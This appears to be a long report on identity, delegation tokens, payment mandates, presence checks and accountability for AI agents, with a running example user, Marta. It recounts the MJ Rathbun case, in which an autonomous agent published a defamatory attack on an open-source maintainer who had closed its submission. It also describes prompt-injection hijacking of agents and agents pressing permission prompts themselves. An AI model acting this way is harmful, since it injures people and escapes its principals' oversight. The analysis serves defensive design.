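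*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reviews the existing standards and concludes that OAuth handles one handover well but has no adequate method for longer chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors across different kinds of OAuth tokens, which currently lack one.

### Payment mandates

A token like Marta's gives the airline a limit to check, but if she later disputes the payment, her bank will want evidence that she approved that particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides this evidence through "mandates", which are digitally signed authorisations. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, while a payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

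Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which refers to one finished purchase. (Earlier versions of AP2 used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".) Marta can look at the flight and approve the closed mandates herself, or approve open ones in advance so that the agent can buy while she sleeps. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, she can restrict the merchants and the items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds restrictions on the payee, the card, the price range, the total budget and whether the agent may reuse the mandate.

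When the agent finds the flight, the airline signs a checkout document with the details and the price of €372. The agent creates the two closed mandates, linked by a hash of the airline's document, and signs them with its own key. If someone changes the flight or the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that dispute processes have to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Marta's open mandates record the first two, and comparing them with the closed mandates answers the third. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance website, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, combines the customer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one record.

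AP2 also tries to prevent double spending, but it relies on the agent to do so. The agent must not create overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. A faulty or hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so a company that sees all the payments, such as the card issuer, should keep its own count.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is often mentioned alongside AP2 but focuses on identifying the agent. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to the merchant, so the merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. The agent can also pass on information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer. This helps the merchant decide whether to let an agent in, but it is weaker evidence of what the customer asked for than a mandate she signed.

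### Signing every request

Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a general method for software to identify its operator to any website. Websites have long identified visiting software by its internet address and by a short label it sends about itself, which anyone can copy.

With Web Bot Auth, a company that operates agents publishes a public key at its own web address. Its software signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address. As with AgentKit, the signature covers the name of the website and a time limit, so a copied signature won't work on another website or after the limit expires. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. South calls this a "passport for agents" and names Browserbase, Cloudflare and Vercel among the companies working on it.

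The method suits agents that click through ordinary web pages in a browser. These agents usually don't request an OAuth token, because they appear to the website only as a logged-in user.

The signature identifies the operator, but not the principal. If 500 agents from Browserbase arrive at a ticket site, the site can verify that Browserbase runs them, but not whether they work for 500 fans or one tout. South also sees a risk of a two-tier web that admits known agents and restricts anonymous ones. That would probably be hardest on people who run their own agents at home.

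### Keys that the agent cannot copy

All these signatures depend on the keys being kept safe, and agents' keys often aren't. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In 2025 attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The malicious code used AI tools already installed on the machines to search for credentials.

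Ganesan's proposal, from November 2026, starts from passkeys, the fingerprint logins that are replacing passwords. A passkey is a secret key that works for one website and often stays in a secure chip in the user's device. The browser checks which website the user is on, so the passkey won't work on a convincing fake. But the user has to touch or glance at the device every time, so an agent can't use a passkey on its own.

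As in human.tech's system, the AI model never holds a key. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. Marta uses her own passkey to sign a mandate that names the agent's key, the airline, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The mandate also lists the actions that need her fresh approval.

If an attacker's text on a web page sends the agent to an imitation of the airline's site, the authenticator has no key for that address. It gets the address from the software that runs the agent, not from the model, so an attacker can't falsify it by misleading the model. The authenticator refuses any purchase outside the mandate. If a purchase needs approval, Marta's phone shows her the details, and her approval is valid only for that purchase.

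The service can use each signature to check whether the agent is acting within its mandate and whether a human approved this specific action. A signature that shows human approval comes close to proving that Marta was present. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's mandate has to fit inside the first agent's, though the token exchange standard doesn't require this. The authenticator also keeps a signed log of what it approved and refused.

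Nobody has built a complete version yet, so there is no evidence on how well it works or whether people would read the approval requests. An attacker with administrator access to the computer could bypass the check on which program is asking for a signature. The hardware also produces evidence that different services could use to link an agent's visits, which would undermine the privacy that per-service pseudonyms are meant to provide. Ganesan leaves an unlinkable version to future work.

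### Where the work stands in late 2026

| Work | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and Token Exchange | IETF | Published standards |
| OpenID Connect | OpenID Foundation | Published standard; white paper on agents in 2025 |
| AIMS, an overall model for agent identity | IETF | Working-group draft |
| Records of chains of agents | IETF | Early drafts; McGuinness's was due to expire on November 1 unless renewed |
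| Web Bot Auth | IETF | Proposal |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance | Contributed in April as a basis for standards |
| Agent identity project | NIST | Concept paper and summary of comments |
| The three-token framework | None | Research proposal |
| Agent Authenticator | None | Design without a full implementation |

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, began its work on agents on April 28, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). One working group, co-chaired by members from Amazon, Google and Okta, covers how users authenticate and instruct agents. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the other, which covers payments. Google handed AP2 to the alliance along with version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Shops can already adopt mandates through the Universal Commerce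 Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes this as an optional extension in the protocol's August 2026 version, and it works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

In April, AIMS was an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and its security sections were unfinished, according to Otsuka and colleagues. By November, an IETF working group had adopted it. Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, has written a separate draft that gives every agent its own signing key.

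NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that had no accompanying implementation guidance as of April. Another part of the agency started an initiative on agent standards in February.

These standards are easiest to use inside a company, where one login system can cover all staff and tools. An employer's login provider can already decide which applications an employee's agent may reach. But a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite found that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

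### Genuine tokens for the wrong thing

Even a fully valid token may not help in counting people. The airline can count passengers by name, but the government consulting on a railway line may not want names. Suppose it accepts comments from agents with an OpenID login, and Marta registers an agent with each of her three email accounts. The government receives three tokens, each with a different subject, a named agent and permission to submit one comment. Nothing in them shows that the accounts belong to the same person.

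South and colleagues allow a delegation to be based on a personhood credential instead of an email account. The subject field could then hold Marta's pseudonym for the consultation, which would be the same for all three agents, while the actor field would still distinguish them. None of the standards in the table requires this arrangement.

Ganesan mentions personhood credentials as a complementary way to prove that a human, not an AI, is present, but a credential doesn't prove this once an agent can use it. The approval flag in Ganesan's design would be better evidence of presence, while the credential would be used to count distinct people.

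The other gap is between the recorded scope and what the user meant. Marta wanted to be in Lisbon by Friday for her cousin's wedding on Saturday, but the agent took Friday as the deadline for buying the ticket, and on Thursday it bought one for the following Tuesday. The scope she had approved on her phone listed "Lisbon", "€400" and "Friday", which fit both meanings.

The airline's checks all passed, and the token is good evidence that Marta authorised the purchase. With AP2, the mandates would have matched too. A human assistant who knew about the wedding would have had no authority to buy that ticket, because his legal authority would have depended on what he reasonably believed she wanted, whereas the airline's server compares the booking only with the fields in the token. Otsuka and colleagues list checking an agent's actions against its user's intent among the gaps that no current technology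 closes. A field for the travel date would have prevented this mistake, but either Marta or the agent would have had to realise beforehand that it was needed.

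## When should a service insist that the person act in person?

Marta's agent bought the wrong flight to Lisbon because the scope she had approved allowed it. The airline could have sent the booking to her phone and waited for her fingerprint before taking payment. She might have noticed that the flight left on Tuesday, after the wedding, or she might have been in a meeting, seen "Lisbon, €372" and touched the sensor without reading further.

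A presence check is worthwhile if the person is likely to pay attention, or if the service wants her presence for its own sake. Otherwise it does little more than add a tap.

### What each check shows

When Marta logs in with a passkey, the site sends her device a random challenge, and the device signs it together with two flags, which Ganesan lists as user presence and user verification. Presence means somebody touched the device. Verification means the device recognised a fingerprint or face, or accepted a PIN. So the site learns that somebody who can unlock this device did so just now. That is usually Marta, but it could be a partner whose fingerprint is also on the phone, or a colleague who knows her PIN. The signature also looks the same whether she started the login herself or her agent started it and asked her to touch the sensor.

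An "Allow" button on a screen is even weaker evidence that a person acted. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested phone-operating agents built on the Doubao, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models, which answered apps' permission pop-ups themselves while trying to finish a task. Software that can see a button can press it, so a service that wants a person to act needs a gesture that hardware checks. Companies have begun to sell such checks for use with agents. A company called Token introduced fingerprint authentication for agents in October, according to Burt (2026) in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*.

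A live face check often asks the person to turn her head, so that a printed picture won't pass. It is better evidence than a PIN that this is the enrolled person, because she can't give her face to a friend as she could a PIN. But she can pass the check and then hand over the work, as some couriers do with rented accounts, and an attacker who feeds a deepfake straight into the app may pass without her. Some issuers try to make faking harder when people enrol. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) describes how Humanity Protocol follows a palm print on the phone with an infrared scan of the veins in the hand, which takes special equipment. BrightID has newcomers join a Zoom call with a host who confirms that they are real people, but this is weaker evidence now that deepfakes can be used in video calls.

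EU payment law requires Marta's bank to show her the amount and the payee when she approves an online payment. Her approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, so a hijacked agent can't show her €30 and charge her €300, as long as the bank's app, not the agent, displays the screen. In the Lisbon case, though, the amount and the payee were both right. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approvals for agents, concludes that an approval protects only the effects the person is asked about, and the bank doesn't ask Marta about dates.

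A service can check the most when someone appears in person. A clerk can compare Marta with her passport, ask her what she is signing, and notice a man standing too close behind her. But the visit takes half a morning, and it only works if the clerk does these checks properly, which the notaries in the foreclosure scandal didn't. It suits rare events, such as enrolling for a credential or replacing a lost one.

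None of these checks shows that she read what she approved or thought it wise.

### How closely people look

Researchers studied warnings and permission requests long before agents began to send them. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of the online group could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

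People do heed some warnings. The following year, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published data on more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, probably in part because certificate warnings were so often false alarms.

Login requests wear people down in the same way. Microsoft said in 2022 that about 1% of users accept the first login request they receive that they didn't start. That September, an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept sending requests until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft later made users of its login app type in a number from the login screen, which is hard to do without seeing that screen. The number doesn't help when the agent started the login, because the agent can pass it to Marta.

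Requests come far more often with agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests by an early count, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work.

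Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may well do better. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since they were the same throughout each session.

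Developers also report approving agents' actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% believed they read approval requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One person they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

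Many people turn approval requests off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users do so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

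All these people work with software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the participant had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only those that a model had flagged, which included all seven. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

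The group that approved everything blocked 60% of the unrequested acts, the group with the model 54%, and the group with its own rules 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested acts they saw. Perhaps they trusted whatever got through rules they had written. The groups were small, and Yan added some participants to the third without random assignment, so the ranking of the three designs is less certain than the overall finding that people let many unrequested acts through, even when they had been told to supervise and had to do so for only eleven minutes.

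### Forty small acts a day

Suppose Marta has started repairing and selling bicycles, and her agent does 40 small tasks a day for the business. Thirty cost nothing, such as answering buyers and booking couriers. Eight are payments of about €5 and two are payments of about €30, so she spends about €100 on an ordinary day. The business account holds €3,000. One morning, instructions hidden on a supplier's web page hijack the agent, and it starts taking her money.

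**Marta approves every act.** She is interrupted 40 times a day, or once every 24 minutes of a 16-hour day. Yan's participants needed about eight seconds per decision, so approving takes her a little over five minutes a day, or 32 hours a year, not counting the time to get back to what she was doing. The hijacked agent requests €300 for a set of wheels. If Marta is as alert as Yan's participants, she approves such a request 40% of the time and loses €120 on average, or about €260 if she is as alert as Anthropic's testers. The agent can then ask again, so only the balance limits her total loss.

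**Marta approves payments above €20.** She is now interrupted twice a day, but a hijacked agent can empty the account with 150 payments of €20 without asking her once. The threshold needs a running total, as in the EU's payment rules. A bank may let an online payment of up to €30 through without the customer's approval, but only until such payments add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. Marta could cap her small payments at €50 a day. Payment limits also don't cover acts that involve no payment, such as sending an insulting message to every past customer. If she also has to approve deletions and messages to strangers, perhaps three a day, she is interrupted five times a day.

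**She grants a scope and reads a log.** The scope lets the agent spend up to €120 a day with suppliers she already uses. The agent can't delete anything or message strangers. Her bank and other services refuse anything outside the scope. Nothing interrupts her, and in the evening she reads a 40-line log. The hijacked agent can waste €120 a day on parts she doesn't need until she notices, which comes to €840 if she reads the log only once a week.

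| What Marta does | Interruptions a day | Most she can lose without approving anything | Most she can lose by approving without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every act | 40 | Nothing | €3,000 |
| Approves large payments, deletions and messages to strangers; small payments capped | 5 | €50 a day | €3,000 |
| Grants a scope and reads a log | None, plus the log | €120 a day | No approvals to give |

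Approval protects Marta only while she is paying attention, but the scope protects her even when she isn't, because the bank will refuse if the hijacked agent tries to transfer €3,000 to a stranger. The log helps with mistakes she can reverse, such as buying parts she can send back, but is nearly useless for a message that 200 people have already read. She will probably skim the log too after a few months, though 57.9% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a lasting record of this kind.

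The best arrangement for her is therefore to give the agent a scope with a cap for ordinary business, and to approve the few acts that fall outside it or that nobody can undo herself. This might interrupt her once a day. *Approve What, Exactly?* finds something similar in simulation, where fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

No single service sees all 40 acts, however. Each service that asks for a fingerprint adds just one request, and gains useful evidence if Marta later disputes what happened. Together the requests use up her attention, and the bank's request about €3,000 arrives among 39 others. A service that accepts a scoped delegation for minor acts leaves her more attention for important ones. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Needs Better Fraud Controls, Not More Friction* (2026) makes a similar argument about shopping. In one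 example of how scopes reduce interruptions, confining Claude Code to a "sandbox", a closed-off area in which it can act freely, cut its requests by 84%, according to Anthropic figures in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### People who can't pass the check

Suppose a stroke leaves Ilse unable to unlock her phone. Her daughter Marta holds her power of attorney, which the bank must accept at the counter, but the bank's app requires a scan of Ilse's face. A service that insists on Ilse's presence defeats the purpose of the power of attorney, which lets Marta act when her mother can't. It should instead require Marta's presence and record that she is acting for her mother, as the Dutch login system does.

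Others can make their own decisions but need help carrying them out. A man who can't use his hands may rely on an agent to fill in forms, and for him the agent is more like a keyboard than a representative. A rule that he must fill them in without the agent excludes him from the service. Biometric checks can also exclude people. DiResta notes that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, and that failed checks in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept people from food rations they were entitled to. Faces and fingerprints change with age, so the checks are least reliable for many of the people who depend most on public services.

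Some people also lack the right device or don't want to use it this way. In the US, people who apply for public benefits online often have to create an account and sometimes prove who they are. Digital Benefits Network's *Digital Doorways to Public Benefits* (2025) collected their experiences. Biometric Update's *Digital ID presents challenges for some accessing public benefits online* describes a 61-year-old retired truck driver with no home computer, whose first instinct when his phone asked for a selfie was to put the phone under a tyre and drive away.

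Services usually solve this by offering another route, such as a PIN, a phone call or an office visit. Attackers will look for the easiest route, so a bank that accepts either a face check or a phone call is only as safe as the phone call. That is a good reason to make the other route a branch visit for large transfers. Food benefits are different, because a fraudulent claim costs the state some money while a wrong refusal can leave someone without food.

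How much privacy a person loses depends on where the check happens. With a passkey, Marta's fingerprint never leaves her phone, and the site can't link her visits to those she makes elsewhere. A face check on the service's own computers gives an image of her face to a forum that should know only her pseudonym. Frequent checks of any kind also record when she is awake and near her phone. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives in July, Stanley (2026) warned that if websites all start demanding digital ID, tracking may become "inescapable". The testimony concerned identity documents, which reveal much more than well-designed presence checks, but websites that get used to asking for presence checks may find it easy to ask for identity documents too.

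### Where being there is the point

The WhatsApp group became humans-only after a member's agent answered for him, though there had been no fraud or spam. Its members had joined to talk to one another. At a webinar DiResta ran, someone's AI notetaker joined, and the participants, unsure of the etiquette, discussed it and let it stay. The two decisions are compatible because the notetaker was labeled and there to listen, while the agent in the chat spoke as its owner.

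Requiring a fingerprint for every message in a group chat would be excessive, and a member could still paste in what his agent had written. A clear rule and a moderator who knows the members will do more. Presence checks are more useful among strangers, because the time they take limits how many conversations one person can run through an agent. If a dating site required a one-minute live check each day in every active conversation, someone with five matches would spend five minutes a day, while someone whose agent was running 1,000 conversations would need almost 17 hours. Five minutes a day is still a lot to ask of honest members, so a site might require the checks only of members with more than, say, ten active conversations.

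Surveys are another case because they exist to find out what people think. The study by Wu and colleagues required respondents to state whether a human or an automated agent was answering. Five submissions were self-identified as coming from bots or language models. The researchers excluded another after reading it, and one of its answers began "A strong survey response would be:". More careful automated submissions could have gone unnoticed. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that no single method reliably solves the problem of bogus respondents.

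It might not matter if agents answered surveys, as long as they gave the answers their principals would have given. Pew tested something close to this with "digital twins", AI models that stand in for survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially many errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. An agent that has read years of its principal's email might do better, but that needs testing. Until then, a pollster who wants people's own views has good reason to insist that they answer for themselves. A fingerprint check at the start of the questionnaire would stop agents that run unattended, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the questions to her agent. Online exams have the same problem. An interviewer in the same room would notice if someone did this.

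### What the public accepts

The public is least willing to use a credential on the services that most need to count people. In November 2025, DiResta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked Americans where they would use one. More than 75% said they would for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said so for social media. DiResta gave these rounded figures before the survey was published. Banks and hospitals already know their customers by name, so an anonymous proof of personhood adds little there. It would be much more useful to a social network with a million fake accounts.

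*Verifying Humanness* (Sharma, 2025) found that people preferred credentials issued by governments for government services, and by private companies under some oversight for social media. One participant said they didn't want a government-issued credential for social media. That fits a Center for Democracy & Technology poll of 1,008 US adults, reported by MeriTalk, in which 74% were concerned about the privacy and security of personal data held by government agencies.

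People can support a check that they don't expect to work. In a February survey of 1,000 US adults, respondents overwhelmingly backed age-verification laws, but almost all thought the laws wouldn't work (Fortune, 2026). People who want human company may also not want to prove that they are human. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% of US adults said AI would weaken bonds between people, but this doesn't show that they would accept a fingerprint scan to join a forum.

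People say they want AI agents to ask before acting. Most people in the Visa survey wouldn't let AI spend anything without approval, and Yan's participants chose "ask" for four rules in five. A service that followed these preferences would send people so many requests that most would soon approve them without reading. Preferences about private information are firmer, and a service can follow a refusal without interrupting anyone. In Yan's study, 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private data, more than for any other category, and 61.7% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

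## Can a principal be held to account without being named?

When someone commented on its code, the agent MJ Rathbun told the person who ran it. The operator, who has never given a name, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent later attacked, told the story in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

### What became known of MJ Rathbun

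matplotlib accepts new code only from people who can show that they understand it. In February 2026 the agent submitted a change that Shambaugh had written up as a practice task for beginners, which had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. He closed the submission. The agent then published about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom", partly on the basis of invented details. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its post and not to his. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw the article.

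The agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code, continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours into that period, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that the agent was working by itself. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down".

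The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

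In Weiss's magazine interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and another to Google.

A personhood credential would have let matplotlib keep out the operator's other agents. GitHub could have done more, because it hosted both the agent's code and its blog. If it had required a credential for every account and counted people and their agents together, a suspension would have removed any personal account the operator had too. That would have given the operator a stronger reason to read the agent's posts than the risk of losing a throwaway account. But the credential would not have stopped the post, because the operator could have published it on another site. It also would not have named the operator or compensated Shambaugh.

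### Five sanctions

| Sanction | Whom it deters | What privacy it costs | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | Almost nobody | None | A service that wants no agents |
| Suspend the person's pseudonym at one service | People who want to keep using that service | None | A moderator with a grudge |
| Suspend the person across services | People who want to use any of them | Each service learns of bans elsewhere | Any service that adds to the list, or a government that controls one |
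| Take a deposit or require insurance | People with money to lose | The payment may reveal the payer, and an insurer knows the name | False claimants, and whoever decides the claims |
| Hold the person's identity in escrow | People whom a court can reach | A record linking person and agent exists | The state, or anyone who breaks into the record |

Suspending an agent barely affects a principal who can copy its instructions to a new account in minutes. It is still a good first step, because it stops the harm immediately and causes an honest principal little inconvenience.

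Suspending a pseudonym affects the person behind it, and a service can suspend it partly or fully. Adler and colleagues suggest that a principal who fails to deal with the harm her agent does should temporarily lose the ability to verify agents. Marta could then still use the forum herself. This works only if her agent identified itself. If it had logged in as her, the forum could not block Marta and her agent separately.

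In 2007, cryptographers described a way for a ban to follow Marta from one service to the next without anyone matching her pseudonyms. Suppose the forum publishes the pseudonyms it has banned, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. When Marta joins the marketplace, her phone proves in zero knowledge that her forum pseudonym, *F*(*s*, forum), is not on the list. The marketplace learns that the forum has not banned her, but not which member she is or whether she is a member. If the forum has banned her, her phone can't produce the proof, and the marketplace turns her away. In the simplest version, the phone has to make one comparison for each pseudonym on the list.

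The loss of privacy is small, but one hostile moderator could shut Marta out of every service that uses the list, and a government that controls a single service could do the same to its critics. Shared bans therefore suit offences that any service would punish, such as fraud, but not quarrels over one forum's rules.

A deposit can cover a victim's losses even if the principal is never named. Suppose Marta must deposit €100 with the marketplace before her agent may trade, using a payment method that doesn't identify her. If the agent cheats a buyer of €60, the buyer is repaid from the deposit, and Marta has to top it up before the agent can trade again. But if the agent cheats ten buyers of €60 each, €500 of their losses remain unpaid. If the marketplace keeps what Marta forfeits, it shouldn't decide the claims.

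Deposits are also hardest for people with little money to afford. One reader of Shambaugh's blog proposed that matplotlib charge agents $100 in Bitcoin with each submission. That $100 is about 140 hours' pay at the Indonesian wage in the Idena study.

Insurance spreads the cost of any damage an agent causes. An insurer could give Marta's agent a certificate showing that it is covered for up to, say, €10,000, and the marketplace could check the certificate without learning her name. The insurer would know her name and would raise her premium after a claim. But Shambaugh told Weiss that insurers will find it hard to price such risks until the law settles who is responsible.

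### A name that only a court can open

Under escrow, somebody holds the link between an agent and its principal and discloses it only when the law requires. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a system that China has built, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. They work at a technology company and at public bodies that take part in the system. If Marta lived in China, she would use it as follows:

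1. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a government data agency. It passes her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks her face and her identity.
2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number that stands for her only in its dealings with SIC. It does not send her name.
3. SIC registers her agent's public key under that number and issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent. She repeats this step for each new agent, but not the face check.
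4. The agent presents a proof based on this credential to any service that asks for one, and the service keeps a record.

If the agent defrauds someone, a legal authority takes the record to SIC, which must hand over the reference number. The authority then takes that number to the ministry, which supplies the name. SIC knows the agents but not Marta's name, and the ministry, which knows who she is, doesn't know which agents are hers.

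This separation depends on two institutions, not on cryptography. He and colleagues concede that nothing technical would block an improper request if both agencies complied, and both belong to the same state. They argue that approaching two agencies at least leaves a record, but the record helps only if someone outside the government can see it. DiResta describes a stronger safeguard in Estonia, where citizens can look up who has accessed their data and when.

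Another option is to split the link cryptographically, so that, for example, any three of five bodies must cooperate to recover a name. He and colleagues accept that this would be harder to abuse, but they expect the state would appoint all five. Neither arrangement would meet Adler and colleagues' requirement of unlinkable pseudonymity. In 2024 they mentioned the ministry's identity service, then still a proposal, as an example of the invasive checks they feared.

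Whether escrow is acceptable depends on whom the principal has more reason to fear. If Marta mainly fears shops and platforms, escrow protects her because none of them learns her name, but if she mainly fears the state, escrow gives it the information she wants to keep from it. He and colleagues advise against using escrow where courts can't restrain the authorities. They do not say whether this is the case in China, which they treat as a legal question outside their paper.

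Even with good courts, the grounds for opening the record may widen. DiResta's example is the US Social Security number, which was introduced in 1936 to record pension payments. The card carried a notice that it should not be used for identification. In 1943 an executive order required federal agencies to use the number in new record systems. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and banks had to collect it starting in 1970.

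He and colleagues argue that victims have a legal remedy only if a harmful act can be reliably traced to a definite person. That is true of lawsuits, but victims can be compensated in other ways. British motor insurers jointly run a body that compensates people hurt by hit-and-run drivers who are never found, and a levy on agents could pay for something similar. Tracing may also identify the wrong person, since the record of a rented credential leads to whoever rented it out.

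Shambaugh probably could not have learned the principal's name through escrow. On his blog he called the post defamatory, but he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because its false statements did not seriously damage him. On that view, a court would have had no wrong to investigate. GitHub could still have suspended the principal's pseudonym for breaking a rule against harassment.

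### Does silence give a bad principal away?

Adler and colleagues hope that suspension will discipline principals even if verifying agents is optional. They argue that principals with nothing to hide will verify their agents, so people will come to distrust unverified agents, a process economists call "unraveling".

Suppose a marketplace charges each agent a fee equal to what it expects that agent to cost it. Five agents will cost it €0, €10, €20, €30 and €40, and verification would show which is which. If nobody verifies, each pays the average, €20. The principal of the €0 agent can save €20 by verifying. The average among the other four then rises to €25, so the principal of the €10 agent verifies too, and so on until only the €40 agent is unverified.

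Now suppose verifying costs each principal €8 in time and worry. The first three still verify, but the fourth does not, because she would pay €30 plus €8, which is more than the €35 average she pays if she and the fifth both stay unverified. Add a sixth principal, who is harmless but can't verify or doesn't dare to. Her agent lowers the average for unverified agents enough that the €20 principal also does better by not verifying. The four unverified agents cost €0, €20, €30 and €40, so each of their principals pays €22.50. The harmless principal pays for trouble that others cause, and their failure to verify is now weaker evidence against them.

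The sixth principal represents many people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity usable online, and they name refugees as a group that may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could also keep credentials from its critics, for instance by blocking the hardware needed to enrol. A dissident who could get one may not believe that it is anonymous. The risk of prison would matter more to her than the €8 cost of verifying, so a marketplace fee would not persuade her to verify.

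The example also makes the credential look more useful than it is, since it assumes that verification reveals how much trouble a principal will cause. A personhood credential shows only that a person exists whom this service has not suspended. A fraudster with a new credential, or one rented for about $13, can verify as easily as anyone. Unlike an honest principal, he expects to lose the credential, so verifying is more like leaving a small deposit than showing a good record.

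Adler and colleagues see two further dangers. Readers may dismiss genuine unverified speech as disinformation. And if verified people keep behaving badly, others may feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to seem trustworthy, which would lead to the same pressure to disclose, this time for names. A service can limit the damage by charging unverified agents only where they can cause losses it can measure, as in trading, and not charging for unverified speech.

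### Who pays

Suspending a pseudonym doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed, and the law on who must do so is only partly settled. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to pay about C$650 in damages under ordinary negligence law because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

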